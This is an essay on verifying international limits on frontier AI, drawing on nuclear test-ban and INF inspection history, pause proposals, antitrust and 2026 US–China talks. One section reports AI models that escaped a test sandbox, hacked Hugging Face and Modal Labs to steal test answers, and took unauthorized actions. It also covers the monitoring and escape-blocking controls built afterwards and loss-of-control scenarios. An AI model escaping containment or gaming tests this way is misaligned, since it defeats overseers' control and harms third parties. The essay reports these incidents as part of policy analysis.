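Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in a "dead zone", along with cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that most fitted their theory, though they scored the technologies themselves and already knew which negotiations had failed.

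They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military AI systems look much like civilian ones, and inspectors would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, although a violation might then be discovered only after it has done damage.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, puts the computing behind frontier AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve scientists, paying customers, spies and soldiers.

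AI data centres are clearly highly integrated. How distinguishable they need to be depends on the rule. If a limit covered only military training, inspectors would have to find out what each model was for, but if it covered every training run above a certain size, they would need to know only the size. The CTBT avoids a similar problem by banning peaceful explosions too. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1930s could have banned all mechanised vehicles, so that nobody had to tell military ones from civilian ones. The economic cost would have been enormous. A ban on all large training runs would cost much less, but probably far more than giving up nuclear excavation.

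Even inspectors who only wanted to know the size of a run might examine how many chips there were, how they were connected and how busy they were. Daley warns that the inspectors could then work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, which sites did secret work and how a company trained its best models.

### How much doubt is tolerable

No system detects every violation, so governments have to decide how much risk they can accept, as the superpowers did when they argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) studied such decisions from the first plans for international control to the Reagan administration. She found that governments agreed on verification when the key people at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought that workable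 checks would have tolerable drawbacks. Opponents of a treaty made the real difficulties worse to block it.

The official American standard for verification leaves a lot of room for argument. In the 1980s the negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. The same instruments could therefore meet Nitze's standard but not Baker's. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued in 1985 that treating all violations as equally important would make arms control politically unsustainable.

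During the dispute over Soviet test yields, American officials also quoted a larger error than necessary. Seismologists can combine several independent kinds of measurement, which partly cancels out their random errors. If each of *Z* methods is accurate to within a factor of *K*, the combination is accurate to within a factor of *K*^(1/√*Z*). Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Van der Vink and Paine report that the US government didn't formally combine the measurements and kept telling policymakers that the factor was 2. It also refused to publish yields the Soviet Union had supplied, although it had Soviet permission to do so.

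Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters less than Gallagher does. They argue that if inspections exposed no secrets, both governments could accept whatever checks their most suspicious critics demanded. That would satisfy critics who were worried about cheating, but inspections could not resolve other objections. The Reagan administration, for example, announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) similarly found that success in resolving disputes under three missile treaties depended mainly on the parties' commitment to arms control.

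### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these problems worsen one another. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance and let monitors follow it. Each country fears spying, so it limits what the monitors can see. These limits leave doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home use to demand stricter verification. The monitors then need more access, which increases the fear of spying.

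Progress in AI may make it easier to find a hidden training run, but it could also make it easier to extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of computing totals might show how often a company runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. Governments also have to consider what a future AI system could learn from data that a rival stores today.

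In the numerical example, better analysis might raise *u* from 0.3 to 0.45, enough to make an agreement possible when *c* is 50. But if better analysis also raised *c* to 100, *s* would be 0.45 + 10/100 = 0.55, and agreement would be impossible again. Daley doesn't measure either effect, so he shows that better monitoring could make agreement harder but not that it will.

He proposes two main remedies. The first, which he calls filterability, is to design the monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information. Experts would test how much the system leaked, including when someone queried it repeatedly or combined its data with other sources. The inspected country could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on.

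The second is to test claims about cheating before they are used politically. Both sides would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to consider, and independent teams would try them out and publish a range of uncertainty. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the secret parts. This would make it harder for an opponent to present every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement was worthless. Daley wants this work to start before governments settle their positions, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, but in much shorter cycles.

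He expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it. Intelligence agencies can still combine the monitors' reports with other information, and a panel is useful only if both governments trust it.

### Inspectors at the missile plants

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is good evidence against the most pessimistic view. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the two countries needed inspectors.

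The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As agreement came closer, American officials realised that the Soviets would have the same right. Critics called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA wanted to drop inspections altogether.

Each side eventually accepted permanent inspectors at one plant. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with the same first stage as the banned SS-20. The Americans wanted to check every missile that left, but the Soviet Union didn't want them to examine the SS-25. So American engineers built CargoScan, an X-ray machine that scanned railway cars at the gate. It could measure the second stage, whose dimensions differed between the two missiles, without anyone opening the container.

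Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the armed forces more than they would endanger the country.

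Normal work continued during the inspections. At the American plant in Magna, Utah, 400 to 500 vehicles a week passed through the fenced area, according to a history kept online by the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides had one serious dispute, in March 1990, over whether CargoScan was ready, and a missile left Votkinsk during the argument. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls this a rare low point. The two sides agreed on technical changes, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

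Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, said that inspection was oversold and that the treaty needed it for political reasons, because years of claims about Soviet cheating had convinced the public that nothing else would be enough.

A data centre is harder to inspect than Votkinsk. The banned missile was a large object of known size that had to leave through a gate, whereas a trained model can leave as a file over a network. The United States and the Soviet Union were also getting on unusually well by 1987. Still, the INF inspectors showed that rivals can check one fact about a secret factory if they design the instrument for that purpose.

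### Checks that reveal only the answer

Inspection agreements can restrict what inspectors learn in several ways. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors check a particular point but keeps unrelated things out of sight. States have used similar limits for decades. Inspectors under the Korean armistice could count weapons only at designated ports, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could look.

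A neutral organisation could also collect the evidence and report only whether a country had complied. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones. They recommend a new organisation for AI, but expect it to have trouble keeping staff. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who left to join a company could take other companies' secrets along. Iraq's experience shows that a neutral body helps only if intelligence agencies stay out of it.

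Cryptographers have a more precise method, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that feel identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. Your friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You use the colours to tell whether there was a swap, and you repeat the test twenty times. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Your correct answers therefore convince your friend that the balls differ, without revealing which one is red.

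In principle, an AI developer could use such a proof to show that the recorded computing for a training run was below a limit, without disclosing the total or the training method. The mathematics is sound under stated assumptions, but it doesn't establish that the records are accurate, so inspectors would still need something like hardware attestation to connect the records to the chips. These proofs have also usually taken far more computing than the calculation they cover, so a proof about a short usage log is more practical than one about an entire training run.

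Daley cites recent work in which researchers measured and reduced information leaks from six narrowly defined verification tasks. Nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a government determined to spy or cheat. CargoScan was used with that kind of opponent, and its operators had to negotiate exactly how much of each missile appeared in the picture. After it went into service, Soviet officials complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty's rules allowed.

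## What would lead governments and companies to agree on AI limits?

A disaster would probably make governments more willing to limit AI, but it could also make them race harder to build it, as the bombing of Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons. To agree to a limit, companies and governments also need to believe that it won't let a rival get ahead. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for a few weeks, and in September the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither country has agreed to limit how capable its models become.

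### Whether agreement needs a disaster

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of a scare that led to agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, writes that nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the crisis, but nine months after it the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and the PTBT. He adds that Chinese leaders distrust arms control partly because they never went through a similar crisis.

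Both claims are too strong. In 1959 the two superpowers signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent, and the partial test ban began as an American proposal that same year. China also had a nuclear scare. During border fighting in 1969, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and China's leaders left Beijing that October. They responded by improving relations with Washington and kept building nuclear weapons.

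Most of the big shocks of the early nuclear age pushed governments in both directions.

| Event | Kind of shock | Steps towards limits | Steps towards competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Deliberate attack | American plan for international control, never adopted | Stalin's crash bomb programme |
| First Soviet test, 1949 | A rival's success | None | American decision to develop a hydrogen bomb |
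| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Accident | Mass petitions and India's proposal to halt tests | Both superpowers went on testing hydrogen bombs |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Near miss | Hotline and PTBT in 1963 | Soviet missile build-up, partly planned already |

A deliberate attack shows that a weapon works, which makes other countries want it. An accident turns people against the activity that caused it, but the test ban treaty came nine years after Castle Bravo. The near miss of the Cuban missile crisis had the fastest effect, probably because it frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, the two men who could sign an agreement. These four events are too few to support a general rule.

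If one country used AI to attack another's power grid, the victim would probably want better AI of its own. More people might blame AI development itself if a company lost control of a model it was developing, although a government could still decide that only its rivals were careless.

A clear warning may never come. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that AI will have no "Trinity Moment" (a reference to the first nuclear test) because private firms develop it through constant small updates and it affects many fields at once. Some people who fear superintelligence expect the first unmistakable demonstration to come too late to act on. McGuire argues against waiting for a catastrophe because doing so would be a gamble.

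The nearest thing to a demonstration so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly twenty years. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that Beijing first dismissed this as hype, then began to worry that American firms would have such tools while Chinese networks remained exposed. That worry gave Beijing a reason to talk, but it also saw AI agents as a chance to overtake the United States. In June, the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's next models, which may have encouraged other countries to consider Chinese ones. Mythos therefore helped start talks but also intensified the competition.

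### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident during a test of the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models escaped from a closed test environment and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that the models also hacked Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

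OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally".

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in late July. In one, an outside tester had misconfigured an environment and left it connected to the internet. In another, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause around the start of September.

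Both companies then tightened their controls. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stops the model automatically if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Each company also brought in METR to review what had happened.

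These pauses had the same weakness as the moratorium of 1958. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again, and its rivals had no way to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The pauses were also much smaller than the nuclear one, lasting two weeks and covering only part of the companies' training.

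Nobody was hurt, which limited the incidents' political effect. Redwood Research, one of OpenAI's outside reviewers, concluded that the models were trying to get a high score and had no longer-term plan. Some people will find this reassuring, since better monitoring might fix the problem, but others will wonder what models that broke into other companies for a test score would do for a more important goal.

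### Anthropic's conditional offer

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published nearly seven weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued for being able to pause AI development. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. The length of task AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, having previously doubled every seven months.

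Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they think is unlikely. AI could take over most of the work of building AI while people still choose the direction, which they think the evidence supports. In the third future, full recursive self-improvement, AI could design its own successors without people. The occasional misbehaviour of today's models might then grow with each generation until people lost control.

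They think the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would start the pause, what would end it, and who would settle disputes.

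Favaro and Clark consider limits on AI much harder to verify than limits on missiles, for three reasons. A training run is easier to conceal than a missile silo, the chips and electricity it needs have many ordinary uses, and a developer who secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. The first reason is weaker for the largest runs, because satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips. But Favaro and Clark are right about the harder problem of verifying what the chips are computing, which satellites can't show.

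They cite the INF Treaty as proof that rivals can build such a system, but say the infrastructure and trust behind it took decades to develop. The treaty took about six years to negotiate, and the political change that made its inspections possible took less than three, from when Gorbachev came to power to the signing. Even six years would be far too slow for AI if progress continues at its present rate.

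A single company could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which company was ahead. Scientific American fairly criticized the essay as short on specifics, since it names the questions a pause must answer without fully answering them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed within about a day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

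The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later.

A modest request attracts more signatures and requires little of the companies. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked for a six-month pause in the largest training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company stopped. The request in the 2026 statement is smaller, but its supporters include people who could order a pause. The nuclear petitions never had that kind of support. Linus Pauling collected the signatures of thousands of scientists in 1958,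 but the heads of the weapons laboratories mostly wanted to keep testing.

The signatories might also be protecting their own position. A limit on the most advanced models could suit companies that already have them, much as France and China thought the PTBT suited its three original parties. But a limit on everyone's next model would restrict the leaders at least as much as their followers, so whether the suspicion is justified depends on how governments write the rule.

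### What each side would give up

Altman says that pacing AI is in everyone's interest, yet no company expects to slow down alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one company, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, which gives each 3 points, to a race, which gives each 2. But each gets one more point by continuing, whatever its rival does.

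Verification can change this. Suppose a rival would discover secret training with probability *d* and then resume its own. Cheating would be worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. Pausing is worth 3, so it is the better choice once *d* exceeds 50%. If a secret lead would last, making it worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to exceed 87.5%.

A secret lead might matter much more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. By the time the superpowers stopped testing, each had thousands of warheads and the results of hundreds of tests, so a few secret explosions would not have changed either side's ability to destroy the other. A company or country with a secret lead in AI might use its models to build better ones and pull further ahead. Nobody knows whether that would happen, but if a government believes it would, it will demand much better verification than the test ban needed.

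Some developers may have different payoffs. A company might value racing ahead alone at 2.5 instead of 4 if it thought that doing so could end in a loss of control. With these numbers, it would pause if it were at least 67% confident that its rival was pausing too. Verification would only have to reassure such a company, which is easier than deterring one that wants to cheat. Anthropic's conditional offer makes sense for such a company, although one that planned to cheat could make the same offer.

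The money at stake in AI makes limits harder to agree on. Nuclear tests were not a commercial product, whereas Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. A government that stopped AI companies from earning money would face opposition from investors, workers and pension funds.

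Private ownership could make AI limits easier to agree on, because a government could restrict new frontier models but let companies keep selling existing ones, as some proposals for pacing AI development do. Kennedy made a comparable bargain in 1963, when he won his own generals' support for a test ban by promising them underground tests.

### The main objections to a pause

Many critics of a pause emphasise that nuclear treaties came after everyone had seen what the bomb could do. People immediately understand a destroyed city, but the danger from superintelligent AI takes a long explanation and sounds like science fiction to many people. Experts also disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, take the risk of catastrophe very seriously, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, does not.

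The disagreement needn't prevent every kind of limit. Scientists never agreed on how many people fallout would kill, but governments banned atmospheric tests anyway. Countries could also agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a slowdown, so that sceptics would give up little if the danger never appeared. However, fallout was already in children's teeth when people argued about it, while AI's worst predicted harms haven't happened. The summer's incidents are some evidence of danger, but less direct than the evidence of fallout was.

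Another objection, which Zaidi and Dafoe also raise, is that extra bombs eventually stop being useful, but more capable AI may not. But AI is useful only while people can control it. If leaders came to believe that a sufficiently capable model would escape everyone's control, they and their rivals would have the same reason to stop before building it. Persuading leaders of this may be harder than any technical part of an agreement.

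The speed of AI development is also a serious problem, because models change several times a year and governments may take years to agree on a text. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories ask for the instruments and rules to be prepared first, which would help. But a rule that governments can't revise quickly would soon be out of date.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, argues that Anthropic has understated the barriers. He notes that the company's essay never mentions China, whose participation a global pause would require. He thinks China is interested in safeguards largely because they would reduce the American lead, and that governments couldn't enforce a pause without controlling the supply of chips.

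McGuire is equally doubtful about China but proposes a way to change its mind. He puts China about eight months behind in AI and expects it to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He thinks tighter export controls on chips could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to want limits on American AI, and it would be more likely to comply for fear that superior American models would catch violations.

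The nuclear record doesn't support this plan. The American lead was greatest in 1946, when the United States had the only bombs, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own. The main agreements came later, as the two sides grew more equal. McGuire could reply that advanced chip factories are harder to copy than a bomb was, and that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project. But if the United States got two years ahead, its leaders might see little reason to accept even the "modest constraints" he has in mind.

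Each side also distrusts the other's motives for talking. McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race.

### Antitrust law

American companies that agreed to pause AI development together might break antitrust law. The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

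He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
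- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If they all sign a formal agreement, the risk is high.

Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an agreement among competitors.

A safety argument might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competing on price would endanger the public, and the court rejected this as an attack on the purpose of antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

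On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Felstead wrote in June that an agreement is the key element of any case under this part of the Sherman Act, so similar opinions alone would not be enough. The summer's pauses are weak evidence of an agreement, because each company had its own incident to deal with. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government to act, as the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories did. Companies that later arranged a pause among themselves would have less protection.

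Felstead would prefer a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain in new guidelines when they would accept cooperation on safety. He opposes a general exemption, since AI companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

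### US–China talks from May to November 2026

The first government talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed after President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, and China confirmed plans for a government dialogue. In July officials were planning a first round for September. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, expected it to cover basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

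The US and China held AI talks in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported just before Xi's visit to Washington. At the summit there, they established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI.

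The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which let leaders talk in a crisis but did not limit weapons. The test ban came less than two months after the hotline, but negotiators had already been working on it for almost five years, and no comparable draft agreement exists for AI.

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

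Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against rules that could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader deal on AI safety than Bessent did the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him as saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

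This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. McGuire had predicted that neither country would give up AI's advantages in any other military field. But the understanding concerns use, not development, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A person who approves hundreds of targets suggested by a machine is involved in some sense, but outsiders could not easily tell how carefully that person had checked them.

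It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate November session of the dialogue they had promised in September. Competition continued, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

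### Modest talks or talks about limits

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep the US-China dialogue modest, with technical experts meeting regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and prevent misuse. Neither country would promise anything in exchange for a promise from the other. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions as a model, because each government already wanted that policy for its own reasons. They think the two countries might discuss limits later, once they trust each other more.

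McGuire also wants narrow talks for now, but he sees them as preparation for binding limits. Triolo's position is somewhere between the two. He hopes the governments can agree on red lines for activities such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and set up a way to manage crises.

Even a modest dialogue needs the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. The Asia Society analysis is more critical of the American side, which it says also relied on generalists from the White House and the State Department. It argues that in both countries authority lies with people who can't evaluate frontier models rather than with those who understand them. The American centre that tests the models, for example, has no power over their release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days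 because he had worked for Anthropic.

The American and Chinese governments will probably accept only modest talks at present, such as comparing safety tests, but these would not give them a way to check a limit. The seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 avoided this problem by working on instruments for a test ban before their governments had committed to one. American and Chinese experts could do the same for AI by testing ways to verify how much computing a data centre has used, without either government having to promise to slow down first.
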